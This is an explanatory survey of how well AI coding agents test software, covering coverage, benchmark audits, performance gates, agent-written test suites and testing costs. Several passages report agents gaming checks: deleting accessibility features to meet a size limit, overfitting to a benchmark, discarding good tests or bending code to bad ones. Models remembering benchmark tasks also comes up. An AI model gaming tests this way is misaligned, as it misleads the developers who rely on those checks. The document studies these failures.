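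High coverage can even make this worse, because tests for a bad design may depend on its details and fail when somebody tries to replace it. Cooper's team runs a nightly AI check for tests that enforce patterns the team has abandoned. It also runs automatic checks on the program's structure, which she calls fitness functions. One stops certain parts of the product from making further calls to an AI model, because a chain of calls could freeze a live meeting.

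Pike (2026) recommended Cooper's article in *Link* in June and was impressed by these broader checks. Cooper's evidence is her company's experience, and she gives no measurement of whether its code became more coherent. Her argument is still convincing as an account of what coverage leaves out, since duplicated code can be fully covered and give the right results. It is a weak argument against Tan's rule, because stopping regressions is useful even if it doesn't keep the design tidy.

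A bigger weakness is that the rule gives every line equal weight. A 10,000-line program with 90% coverage has 1,000 untested lines, which could include all the code that handles payments.

### What unit tests can't see

Unit tests can cover every line without checking whether the parts work together. Suppose the shop's basket gives the total in cents but the delivery function expects euros. A €5 order then reaches the delivery function as 500, which is above the €100 threshold, so delivery is free. The basket tests check for cents and the delivery tests supply euros, so both sets pass, and together they cover every line. A test that sent the €5 order through both parts and checked the delivery charge would fail.

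End-to-end tests can catch this kind of bug, but only in the features they use. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a social app for music fans that he built with Claude Code. By March, Claude had written 154 end-to-end tests, including 33 for groups of fans following a tour, 28 for shows and 25 for "song battles". None of them tested the app's main purpose, which is to let users find an album, write something about it and post it.

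Eleven tests concerned posts, but they only checked that pages appeared. Other tests needed posts to like or bookmark, so they created them by sending data straight to the server. The server code for creating a post therefore ran and would have counted as covered, although no test filled in the form that users see.

Meiklejohn thinks Claude wrote tests for whatever it had just built, because the details were still in its context, and posting was weeks old by then. His instructions may have reinforced this tendency, since they asked for a test of every new behaviour. After Claude added that rule to the project's instructions on 23 February, it wrote another 113 tests, all for features other than posting. It was arguably following the rule, though he had also asked it to write tests on several other occasions.

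More than 25 of the server's routes also lacked a login check, so anyone could use them without an account. Again, coverage can't detect a missing check. One existing test fetched a post without logging in, so it started to fail when Claude added the check.

The coverage report Meiklejohn asked for showed 42% coverage of the server's request handlers and 263 functions that had never run. With an earlier report, he would have known that much of the server was untested. He would still have missed the most important gap, which was in the posting form, because the form was in the browser and the report covered only the server. Claude also put some of the code for measuring coverage into the live server, which crashed on startup and took the site down.

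This is one developer's account of one project, and he doesn't say that posting itself ever broke. He says the 154 tests were useful and caught real regressions, but they gave a misleading impression of how well Claude had tested the app as a whole.

### Gaps in suites that experts wrote

Experienced test writers leave gaps too. AtCoder, a Japanese site for programming contests, accepts a program if it passes hidden tests written by the people who set the problem. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs in 20,375 accepted programs that people had submitted for 106 problems. They gave coding agents each problem's description and one correct solution, and asked them to write difficult tests. The agents couldn't see the official tests or the programs being checked.

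The researchers then ran the new tests on the accepted programs. They counted a program as wrong only if it failed on an input that the problem allowed and for which other accepted solutions agreed on the answer. Codex, using GPT-5.4, found 589 wrong programs that had passed the official tests, or 2.9% of the sample. Of these, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. Five agents together found 906 wrong programs (4.4% of the sample), including the 589 from Codex.

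The extra checks lowered these counts considerably. Codex's tests initially produced 729 repeatable failures, but in 125 cases a larger vote among accepted programs showed that the expected answer was wrong, and in another 15 the outputs differed only by rounding. Across all five agents, the researchers also discarded 1,094 programs that failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow. A team that trusted every failing test from an agent would have rejected many correct programs.

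The official suites were still slightly better overall at catching ordinary bugs. The researchers reran 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, leaving timeouts out of the comparison. The official tests caught 93.6% of them, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests. Random tests caught about 11 percentage points fewer than the official ones. Codex's tests missed 1,136 of the programs that the official tests caught, so the agents' tests complemented the official ones but couldn't replace them.

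The 589 and 906 are minimum counts, because the agents may have missed some bugs. The sample was the first 200 accepted programs for each problem, or all of them if there were fewer, so the percentages may not apply to the whole site. But the bugs Codex found came from 74 of the 106 problems, and these problems are short and have precise rules. The typical business application has vaguer requirements and less expert test writers, so its tests probably have at least as many gaps.

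Coverage would have been of limited help to AtCoder's test writers. They could have measured it on their own solution, but the tests have to check thousands of other programs, each with different lines and branches.

Tests can also reject good code. This was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Three experts had already reviewed each of the set's 500 tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's new audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

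Auditors found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set of 500. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A correct solution without a function of that name failed before the test could check what it did.

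In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One task came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain tasks or their fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one of these required a parameter from a later version of the software. The description didn't explicitly ask for the parameter, but GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its reasoning. A model's score could therefore be too high because it remembered some tasks, or too low because the tests rejected correct work.

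The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so the rest probably have a lower rate of flaws. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that flaws in the benchmark caused its models' failures, but the examples are specific and anyone can check them. A test that rejects correct code adds as much coverage as a good one.

### Slowdowns that leave every answer correct

As with Claude's C compiler, tests that check only results don't reveal that a program is slow. In *From Code Changes to Slowdowns*, Sun and Kan (2026) found 668 confirmed groups of slowdowns from code changes in nine database systems, including SQLite. The query planner, the part of a database that decides how to carry out a query, was the largest single source, at 27.4%. A bad plan can return the right rows but take far longer to find them. Sun and Kan traced over 95% of the groups to changed code but identified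 the change that introduced the slowdown in only 43.7%.

A performance gate is meant to catch these problems before a change joins the main code. It runs a performance test on the old and new versions, preferably on the same machine, and blocks the change if the new version is slower by more than a set limit. Choosing the limit is the hard part, because running times vary even when the code stays the same. For example, other programs may be using the machine, or the processor may slow down as it heats up.

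Suppose a test takes 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds between runs. If the gate runs each version *n* times and compares the averages, the difference between two equally fast versions has a standard deviation of:

3 × √(2/*n*) milliseconds

With ten runs each, the standard deviation is about 1.34 milliseconds. A limit of three standard deviations would block changes that appear at least 4 milliseconds, or 4%, slower. If the variation follows a normal distribution, each test would wrongly block a harmless change about once in 740 comparisons.

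Even a low false alarm rate adds up in a large project, which may have many performance tests. With 200 independent tests like this one, about 24% of harmless changes would fail at least one. A team merging 500 changes a day would get more than 100 false alarms and would probably start ignoring the gate. A limit of four standard deviations, or about 5.4%, would reduce this to around three a day, but a single test would then miss a real 5% slowdown more often than it caught it. More runs would reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many.

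If 70 changes in a row each make the program 1% slower, its running time roughly doubles (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2). A gate that compares each change only with the previous version would probably let all 70 through. The team can catch the cumulative slowdown by also comparing the program with an older release.

Some measures have little or no noise, so the limit can be much tighter. Forestwalk checks the size of the JavaScript that its users' browsers download and allows an increase of less than 5 kibibytes. In one example, a change failed the check because it increased the size from 700 to 729 kibibytes. The number of instructions a program executes, which Regehr suggested counting for Claude's C compiler, also varies much less than its running time.

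Agents can also game a tight size limit. Cooper reports that agents told only to reduce the program's size sometimes deleted helpful messages or removed features for disabled users. Forestwalk's check now includes guidance on which savings are and aren't acceptable, and it allows the program to grow if the agent gives a good reason. Cooper says agents follow this guidance more reliably when it comes with a failed check than when it is in the general project instructions.

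Agents usually don't add performance tests, even when the purpose of their change is speed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 performance fixes by agents. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark, and 63% didn't change any tests. Projects accepted 51% of the fixes with a performance test and 58% of those with no test changes, but the study found no statistically significant link between the kind of test and acceptance.

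Some of the tests the agents added were almost useless. GitHub's Copilot sped up a function that finds the folder shared by a list of file paths, and added a test requiring it to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version also passed this test, and the code would have to become more than 2,000 times slower to fail it.

Tests have found agents and language models writing very slow code. gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026) summarises a developer's tests of an AI-written version of SQLite, in which finding a row by its ID was about 20,000 times slower than in the original and adding rows was 1,857 times slower. SQLite recognises a search by ID and goes almost directly to the row, but the new version searched the whole table. For 100 searches of a 100-row table, that meant 10,000 steps instead of about 700. This is only a 14-fold increase, so other inefficiencies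 presumably account for most of the slowdown in searches.

This program and Claude's C compiler were both new. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents slow down existing programs that have no performance tests, or how much a gate reduces this.

Agents can also overfit to performance tests. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes leaving an agent running for a month to write a program for searching text with patterns. He told it not to overfit to its benchmark suite but barely supervised it. The program was 1.4 times faster than a widely used Rust library on that suite, but in some cases 10 times slower on a second suite that Luu had kept back to check for overfitting.

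## Tests that agents write for themselves

Carlini's compiler and Bun's port both began with large test suites that people had already written. For new software, an agent often writes the tests along with the code. If it misunderstands a requirement, it can build the same mistake into both, and the tests will still pass.

### Mistakes shared by code and tests

Suppose the online shop's rule is that delivery is free from €50, and an agent reads this as "above €50". It writes a function that charges €4.90 for an order of exactly €50, and a test that expects €4.90. The test runs the faulty line with the input that should expose the error, but it passes because its expected value is based on the same misreading.

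A different author might have caught the mistake. If an agent misreads, say, 5% of requirements and writes both the code and the tests, up to 5% of its features could be wrong and still pass. If someone else writes the tests and also misreads 5%, but their mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, both will misread the same requirement only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

Different agents tend to make related mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), researchers had several agents write the same program in different programming languages and ran the results on a million random inputs. Some programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from two difficult or ambiguous conditions in the specification. Having another company's model write the tests would therefore probably help less than the calculation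 suggests.

A test can also miss a bug even when its expected answers are correct. Luu found an example while studying how agents implement Zstd, a widely used compression format. Some Zstd data has to be read in the reverse of the order it was written, and agents often got this wrong. Their tests for that part of the code used data that was the same in both directions, like the bits 1001, so the faulty code passed. Data such as 1000 could have exposed the bug.

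In one of these runs, the agent identified the bit order as risky, worked out the expected results separately and audited its code. It still chose palindromic test data, which reads the same in either bit order, and the bug remained.

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common such failures are. Three older or smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, wrote missing functions for eight Python projects and tested their own work. The researchers then ran the projects' own tests, which the agents had never seen. In most failed tasks, the code had passed the agent's tests. Some of those tests may have required the wrong result, while others left out the case that mattered. In less than 10% of failures, the agent broke correct code to satisfy a bad test or discarded a good test to protect bad code.

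When the same agent writes the code and the tests, passing tests are weak evidence that the program does what the user wanted. The blog essay *ai generated tests as ceremony* (blog.ploeh.dk, 2026) goes further: "Without human engagement, tests strike me as mere ceremony." This is too harsh, because even a test based on a misreading can detect when a later change alters the program's behaviour.

### Luu's experiment with Zstd

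In August 2026, Luu investigated whether short instructions could get agents to test better. He gave Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the Zstd specification and asked it to write an implementation in Rust. He used 26 versions of the prompt. Most named a testing technique or tool, such as "Use test-driven development", while a default version didn't mention testing. Four more versions gave the agent a skill, a file of longer instructions. Luu ran each version 160 times, half at medium reasoning effort and half at a very high setting. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

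In a follow-up, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu reports average success rates of about 63% at medium effort and 77% at the higher setting, with average costs of $3.50 and $5.50, respectively.

Giving no instructions about testing worked better than most of the alternatives. Only eight of the other 29 versions had a higher success rate. One of those eight, which Luu had included as a joke, told the agent only to make no mistakes, and its runs looked just like the default ones.

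Agents mostly wrote their usual tests and made only superficial use of whatever technique Luu asked for. When asked for fuzzing, for example, they usually sent the program random bytes, which it rejected as invalid before reaching the interesting code. In 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, the agents generated structured data instead, and about half of those 10 runs found real bugs.

When Luu asked agents for differential testing, none wrote a complete second implementation to compare with the first. Agents compared something in 135 of the 160 runs, but when they wrote a piece of code twice, they tended to put the same bug in both copies. Agents with tools for mathematical proof often proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. One assumed that three numbers were within a limit and then proved that they were. Others used logic solvers to prove properties of a calculation but still wrote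 the calculation incorrectly in the program.

Asking agents to audit their finished code also gave mixed results. In 151 of 160 runs, the agent reported a problem and changed something, but it often repeated its original mistake during the audit. The 42 runs that used a separate agent for the audit did worse than the others, although agents might have used one mainly when a run was going badly.

Writing more tests didn't help either. When Luu asked for test-driven development, agents wrote about twice as many tests as usual, but their success rate was below average. Asking them to use Rust's built-in test framework doubled the number of tests at medium effort and raised it by 25% at the higher effort setting, but the success rate didn't improve.

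Many of the extra tests checked easy cases. Zstd can divide data into four streams and store a small table of where each one starts. Agents told to use test-driven development were more likely to test this feature with four identical streams, which can't reveal whether the program mixes them up. They also failed the hidden test for this feature more often.

The best result came from a skill that Luu had written in about two minutes. The skill told agents to think of likely mistakes before they started, then choose checks that would give a different result if they had made one of those mistakes. It also recommended asymmetric examples, but the agent that audited its code and still used palindromic data was following this skill.

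Luu cautions against reading much into the exact ranking. With 160 runs per version and a success rate of about 70%, chance alone gives each version's score a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. Even if none of the 30 versions had any effect, the best and worst would differ by about 15 points on average.

A skill's score can mislead if it includes agents that didn't really use the skill. Agents that did use one skill, from a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, scored below average. The skill's overall score was almost as high as the default's, but that score included seven agents that never opened the skill and nine that opened it only late in the run, all of which succeeded.

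### The rerun with GPT-6 Astra

Luu repeated the experiment with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. At medium effort, the model passed all the hidden Zstd tests in more than 99% of runs, for about $1 a run. It also made better use of the techniques. When told to use fuzzing, it generated structured inputs that reached different parts of the program and found non-trivial bugs. Luu couldn't tell whether this made the finished programs more correct, because nearly every run succeeded whatever the instructions.

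He therefore tried two harder tasks. One was to implement IMAP, the protocol that email programs use to read messages on a server. This had been too difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol. The default again did well with Astra, in 80 runs for each version of the prompt. Some techniques did slightly better but cost more.

The other task was to write a version of Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. Luu prompted the agents about 14 times in each run, but no version of the prompt produced a perfect program, so he compared the share of hidden tests passed. This time many techniques beat the default. Agents given libraries for property-based testing, which checks general rules on many generated inputs, finally wrote the kind of tests those libraries are meant for. Differential testing led agents to examine the program's behaviour more carefully. Test-driven development did poorly again.

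Luu considers the Pandoc results uncertain. He ran each version only 25 times, and the default runs may have been unlucky. An agent's early choices affect everything it builds later, and small changes to a prompt's wording can produce very different results. Pandoc is also only one program. The runs cost about $90,000 at list prices, and Luu would want at least 100 times as many to answer his remaining questions, which would cost about $9 million.

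The results also cast doubt on the idea that test-driven development does badly because writing many small tests encourages agents to fit the program to those tests. If that were the reason, agents that were told to use Rust's built-in framework should have had a similar gap between visible and hidden scores, and they didn't.

The rerun is good evidence that Astra follows testing instructions better than Sol did, but much weaker evidence about which instruction a team should use.

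### Whether writing tests helps agents fix bugs

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,000 runs by six models from late 2025. Each model attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and could decide whether to write its own test files. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote test files on 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved almost as many, 71.8%, but wrote test files on only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files on 97.6%.

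How often each model wrote tests also differed fairly little between the tasks it solved and those it failed. The difference was about one percentage point or less for three models and between 5 and 10 points for the others. It was largest for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, which wrote test files on 92.3% of the tasks it solved and 82.5% of those it failed.

We can't tell from these figures whether writing tests helps, since a model might write more tests when a task is difficult. So the researchers changed the prompts. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write test files, it did so on about 96% of tasks and used 20% more output tokens. It solved 359 tasks, the same number as before, though it failed 27 that it had previously solved and solved 27 that it had previously failed.

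Kimi solved 13 fewer tasks when told not to write test files, and its input tokens fell by 49%. DeepSeek solved nine fewer and used 33% fewer input tokens. None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the tests might still have been useful, since the 95% confidence interval for Kimi ranged from 6.4 percentage points worse without the test files to 1.2 points better.

The effect may be small partly because agents used many of these files to look at a program rather than check it. On tasks it solved, Claude wrote an average of 20 commands to print a value and only five assertions. Agents that wrote no test files could also run the project's existing tests or try something in a one-line command, and the study counted neither.

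Chen and colleagues measured only whether the agent fixed the current bug, not whether the new tests would catch a later regression, which is a common reason for keeping a test.

### Test-driven development with agents

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a failing test, adds just enough code to make it pass, tidies the code and repeats. Because the programmer writes the expected result first, they can't copy it from the code's output. Seeing the test fail also shows that it can fail. Both benefits could help with agents, and the popular skill in Luu's experiment instructs them to work this way.

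In *TDD inside the agent loop*, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks describes a small trial in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs with and without instructions to use test-driven development (TDD). Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs without being told which were which. On the small and medium tasks, Opus usually ranked the two programs written without TDD highest. A TDD program came first once, after the author had improved the instructions, but another program written with the same instructions came last. On the larger task, programs written without TDD took both first and last place.

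Mutation scores were no better with TDD. In the first comparison on the medium task, they were 81.0% and 77.3% with TDD and 84.2% and 89.6% without it. One TDD program added employee counts to dollar totals, and its tests required this wrong result. Some other TDD sessions produced tests that calculated the expected answer by running the program's own code. Writing the test first is meant to prevent this problem, but it didn't do so reliably.

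The TDD runs used about three to eight times as many tokens. This exaggerates the extra computation, because the count includes text that the model had already processed and could reread with little computation.

The author stresses that the sample was very small, with only six programs written without TDD across all three tasks. The author compared the two medium ones with several rounds of TDD programs. Opus also had to use its own criteria for good code. But the trial suggests a plausible reason for the results. Without TDD, agents designed the whole program first. With TDD, they built it up test by test, tended to keep whatever design suited the first test, and left out behaviour their tests missed.

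Yossi Kreinin, commenting on Luu's results, suggested another reason: tests written before the code are less likely to include the difficult cases, because it is harder to know at that point which cases will be difficult.

Some studies have found large gains from test-driven development (TDD). *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) tested agents on building web applications from written requirements. With the model MiniMax M3 and a simple agent, the most flexible form of TDD raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 87.3%. Of the two other models tested, Claude Sonnet and Qwen3.5, one improved by 23.7 points to 91.5% and the other got slightly worse.

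Yu and colleagues also found that their agent did better when it wrote tests before code. On the Python projects, the success rate rose from 68.35% to 78.24% for GPT-5-mini and from 73.63% to 90.77% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Their method also had the agent run its tests and let it revise both the tests and the code for up to ten rounds. For both models, more than half the gain disappeared when the agent couldn't revise its tests. On short programming puzzles, asking GPT-5-mini to write tests first raised its score only from 68.39% to 70.04%.

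Instructions alone can do harm. *TDAD* (2026) reports that telling a small model to use TDD increased its rate of regressions from 6.08% to 9.94%. The instructions took up space that the model needed for information about the project, and it attempted bigger changes without knowing which existing tests they might break. Giving it a short instruction and a list of the relevant tests worked better. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study in which instruction files could make agents run more tests without solving more issues.

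The larger gains come mostly from systems that run tests and give the agent repeated feedback. Strong coding agents already work this way without being told to use TDD, which may be why Luu and Thoughtworks saw no benefit from it. A team using such an agent has little reason to adopt strict TDD without first checking that it helps on the team's own tasks.

### Tests for changes to existing code

Agents have an easier job when the program already exists and they only have to test a particular change. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) studies this case using past changes to 91 Java projects. In 746 tasks, the agent had to write new tests for a change. Each test had to pass on the new code and fail on the old code, to show that it tested the difference. In another 509 tasks, the agent had to update old tests that the change had broken.

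In the July 2026 results, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded on 77.5% of the new tests. The best score for updating tests was 74.6%. Nearly all of the new tests ran and passed on the new code, but about 20% also passed on the old code and so did not detect the change, even though the instructions told the agents to avoid such tests. Success rates for new tests were lower on more recent changes, possibly because the models had seen less of that code in training.

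When the agents' tests did pass, they were about as good as the developers' own. Claude Code's new tests caught 56.6% of the small bugs that the researchers added (the mutation score), compared with 54.2% for the developers' tests of the same methods. Its updated tests caught 44.6%, compared with 46.2% for the developers'. Because developers' tests also miss many of these bugs, a mutation score well below 100% doesn't by itself show that agents are worse at testing.

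However, the agents could read the new code and assume it was correct. If a change contained a bug, they might write a test that required the buggy behavior, as in the "abc" example.

There is less evidence about how well agents' tests work in everyday development. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,232 commits that added tests to ten TypeScript projects. AI agents wrote 16.4% of these commits, but the share ranged from 1.9% in a large Microsoft project to 100% in a small one. The researchers chose projects with many AI-written tests, so the average project probably had fewer.

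The agents' tests contained a median of two assertions, compared with one in people's tests, and used simpler logic. They were about the same length, with a median of 12 lines instead of 11, but didn't include the very long tests that people sometimes wrote. The study didn't measure how many bugs the tests caught. In the project where agents had added all the new tests, developers had removed or modified all of those tests by the latest release.

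The researchers also found that agents' tests increased coverage about as much as people's did, or more. The evidence is weak because they could measure coverage in only three projects, with 59 commits by agents. In two of the projects, agents' tests raised branch coverage by more than people's tests did, but by less than 0.2 percentage points. In the third, people's tests did better.

### What the newest models still miss

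The strongest evidence on recent models is *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026), which asked agents to write complete test suites for 165 command-line programs. The agents had a detailed specification of each program but couldn't see its code or run it. The researchers ran each suite on an average of 74 versions of the program, each with a bug that violated one requirement. They also asked the same models to write the programs from the specifications, and tested those programs with a separate reference suite.

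| Model | Planted bugs caught | Tests that passed on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

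The best models understood most of the requirements, since their own programs passed over 90% of the reference tests. Their tests were mostly correct but left out too much. In one example, a search tool had to accept several files, and the faulty version ignored the second. Opus tested the tool with two files and caught the bug, while Sol tested it with only one. In another, a program had to write a script for the Elvish shell but wrote one for Zsh. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so the Zsh script passed.

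Letting Sol run the correct program raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so it had more trouble choosing what to test than working out the right answers. Its suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites, while Opus's were about 9% smaller. With more reasoning effort, Sol's score rose from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost.

Combining suites from different models helped little. Opus's suites alone caught 54% of all the planted bugs, and adding those from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. If the three models' gaps had been unrelated, the combined suites would have missed only about 18% of the bugs (0.46 × 0.62 × 0.62), but they missed 41%. This doesn't prove that the models misread the same requirements, because some bugs are harder for every model to find. Still, it is another reason not to treat a second model as an independent check.

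These scores may understate how well the agents would do in ordinary work. The researchers designed the planted bugs to be hard to catch, and 73% made exactly one reference test fail. Real bugs are often less isolated. On the other hand, the specifications were unusually detailed. On a sample of 30 programs, Sol caught 25.5% of the bugs with these specifications and 4.0% with the developers' own documentation.

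The judgement that agents test badly is therefore partly out of date. Astra can use fuzzing and property-based testing sensibly when asked, and the best models rarely write a test that rejects a correct program. But they still miss many combinations of inputs and accept results without checking them enough. It is less clear how often the newest models write the same misunderstanding into both their code and their tests. Astra's near-perfect Zstd programs suggest it makes fewer such mistakes on a well-specified task, but most teams give their agents something closer to the developers' documentation.

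## How much test code projects carry, and what it costs

Even the best model in TestSuiteBench missed more than 40% of the planted bugs, mainly because its test suites left too much out. The obvious remedy is to have agents write more tests. Developers sometimes judge whether a project has enough tests by its test-to-code ratio, the number of lines of test code per line of the code being tested. A project with 10,000 lines of code and 8,000 lines of tests has a ratio of 0.8.

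### Reported ratios

Semaphore, a company that runs automated tests for developers, found an average test-to-code ratio of 1.03 among applications built with Ruby on Rails, a framework for making websites. The data came from a site where developers could compare their test suites, which probably attracted people who cared about testing. Rails also sets up automated tests in every new project, so the average for software in general may be lower.

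The database SQLite is an extreme case. Its developers report 155,800 lines of code and about 92 million lines of tests, or 590 lines of tests for each line of code. These are the latest official figures, from May 2023. In January 2017, the ratio was 745 to 1.

Most of the data on agents' test code concern individual changes. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) analysed about 33,600 pull requests that five agents made to popular open-source projects between January and July 2025. For each closed pull request that touched a test file, the study divided the number of lines changed in test files by the number changed in all other files. The median ratio was 0.42 for Claude Code and Cursor, 0.56 for Devin, 0.61 for Codex and 0.87 for GitHub's Copilot.

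These medians are based on lines added or deleted in pull requests, so they don't show how much test code the projects contained. The "other files" include documentation, and the medians leave out pull requests that touched no tests, which were 48% of the total even in July. The medians also vary with the kind of work. Among pull requests linked to a single reported issue, whether or not the project accepted them, Claude Code's median was 0.89 and Devin's was 1.24.

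Few people who build software with agents have published a count of the test code in a whole project. The best example is probably gptme's *Are we tiny?*, which tracks the size of the open-source coding agent, whose developers want to keep it small and simple. On 4 December 2026, gptme had 317,785 lines of source code and 451,419 lines of tests, a ratio of 1.42. Seven weeks earlier the ratio was 1.11, and since then the project had gained 2.9 lines of tests for every new line of source code.

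The developers don't say how much of this code agents wrote. But the tests grew by more than 3,300 lines a day, which would be very hard for a small team to do by hand.

| Source | Lines of test per line of code | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaphore | 1.03 | Undated | Average Rails application on a comparison site |
| SQLite | 745 | January 2017 | All test code and scripts, without blank lines and comments |
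| SQLite | 590 | May 2023 | The same |
| Haque and colleagues | 0.42 to 0.87 | January to July 2025 | Changed lines in agents' pull requests that touch tests, median for each agent |
| gptme | 1.11 | October 2026 | All lines in code files |
| gptme | 1.42 | December 2026 | The same |

These numbers measure different things and don't establish a norm. Frolikov still states one in *Test to Code Ratio*, on the blog of a company that sells testing tools, writing that the old 1:1 ratio is a relic and that the new standard for 2026 is at least 50% test code. But a 1:1 ratio is already 50% test code, so the new minimum equals the old ratio. Frolikov also cites research showing that tests grow faster than other code in mature projects, but this describes how some projects developed and doesn't show that other teams should aim for the same.

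### Why the ratio is a poor target

SQLite's ratio of 590 overstates how much test code people wrote for it, because most of the lines probably belong to one suite of database queries. That suite contains 7.2 million queries and takes up 1.12 gigabytes. It runs them on SQLite and on several other databases, such as PostgreSQL and Oracle, and checks that the databases all give the same answers. SQLite's developers don't break down the total of 92 million lines, but no other suite seems large enough to account for most of it. TH3, the suite that gives SQLite full branch and MC/DC coverage, has about 1.06 million lines, or 6.8 for each line of SQLite.

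The TH3 figure depends on whether you count TH3's own source or the test programs it generates. According to SQLite's *TH3*, it combines test modules with configuration files to produce one long test program in C. In 2018, TH3's source had well over 500,000 lines, while a full test program had more than 850,000.

SQLite's ratio of test code to database code fell by about a fifth between 2017 and 2023, because the test code grew by 0.5% and the database code by 27%. Its testing almost certainly improved, though. In late 2018, the developers introduced a fuzzer that alters both the query and the database file, and it found faults that earlier fuzzers had missed. It runs about 500 million cases a day from 336 starting files, so it adds a lot of testing with few lines of code.

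The same is true of generated inputs on a small scale. For the online shop, a ten-line test could create a million random baskets and check that the delivery fee is never negative. It would soon find that a member who spends €120 is charged −€5. Writing each basket as its own five-line test would take five million lines and catch no more bugs.

A team can also meet the ratio by adding tests that check nothing new. This is even easier than meeting Tan's 90% coverage rule, since the extra tests don't have to run any untested code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Dipongkor and colleagues of 4,882 pull requests by agents. When an agent changed both code and tests, its tests increased coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of cases in Java and 22.5% in Python. The other tests may still have been useful, for example if they checked results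 more carefully than the existing ones, but a team can't tell useful tests from copies by counting lines.

A JavaScript engine that keeps a copy of the Test262 conformance suite with its own code will have a much higher test-to-code ratio than one that downloads the suite for each test run, although both run the same tests. Folder layout also affects the figures. gptme's own breakdown shows no tests for the 61,670 lines in its tools folder because the tests for those tools are in a separate folder.

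Changes to the program also affect the ratio. Even if the tests stay the same, the ratio goes up when an agent replaces three copies of a function with one, and down when it writes needlessly long code. Like very low coverage, a ratio close to zero is a reliable warning, but a team can probably learn little from the difference between 0.8 and 1.4.

### What thorough testing cost one chip maker

The effort a team puts into testing shows how seriously it takes testing better than lines of test code do. Luu describes an unusual example in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small company that designed Intel-compatible processors. When he left in 2013, it had roughly 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers. About 1,000 machines, or 25 for each designer or test engineer, filled half a floor of the building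 and generated and ran tests at all times.

The engineers wrote hardly any tests by hand and had no unit tests. Around 80% of the machines generated and ran new random tests. The other 20% ran the regression suite, which contained every test that had found a bug the engineers later fixed. One run of this suite took three months. If about 200 machines were working on it, a single machine would have needed 50 years.

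Nobody could wait three months before submitting a change, so the designers first ran a much shorter list of tests that took about ten minutes. The company bought the fastest machines it could find for these tests and overclocked them. One or two engineers had the job of sorting through new failures, rejecting false alarms and fixing the test generator when it was at fault.

At Centaur, half the staff tested full time, and for about 10% of the time everyone else stopped adding features and looked for bugs too. Luu estimates from this that 55% of the company's effort went into testing and 45% into development. Without testing, Centaur could have put about 2.2 times as much effort into development (1/0.45).

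In return, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. It did this without routine code review; designers asked for a review only when something seemed especially tricky. Luu guesses that ordinary software companies ship bugs at perhaps a thousand times this rate per employee. If such a company spent 55% of its effort on its usual kind of testing, he would expect it to close only perhaps half the gap. He thinks Centaur did better because it had skilled career testers and ran new tests instead of repeating the same ones on every change.

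This is one former employee's account, and a chip maker has unusual reasons to test thoroughly. It can't easily replace a faulty processor after selling it. The company's processors also had to behave like Intel's, so the engineers rarely had to decide what the right answer was. Luu says he has since used the same approach on many kinds of software and it worked every time, but he gives no comparable bug counts for those projects.

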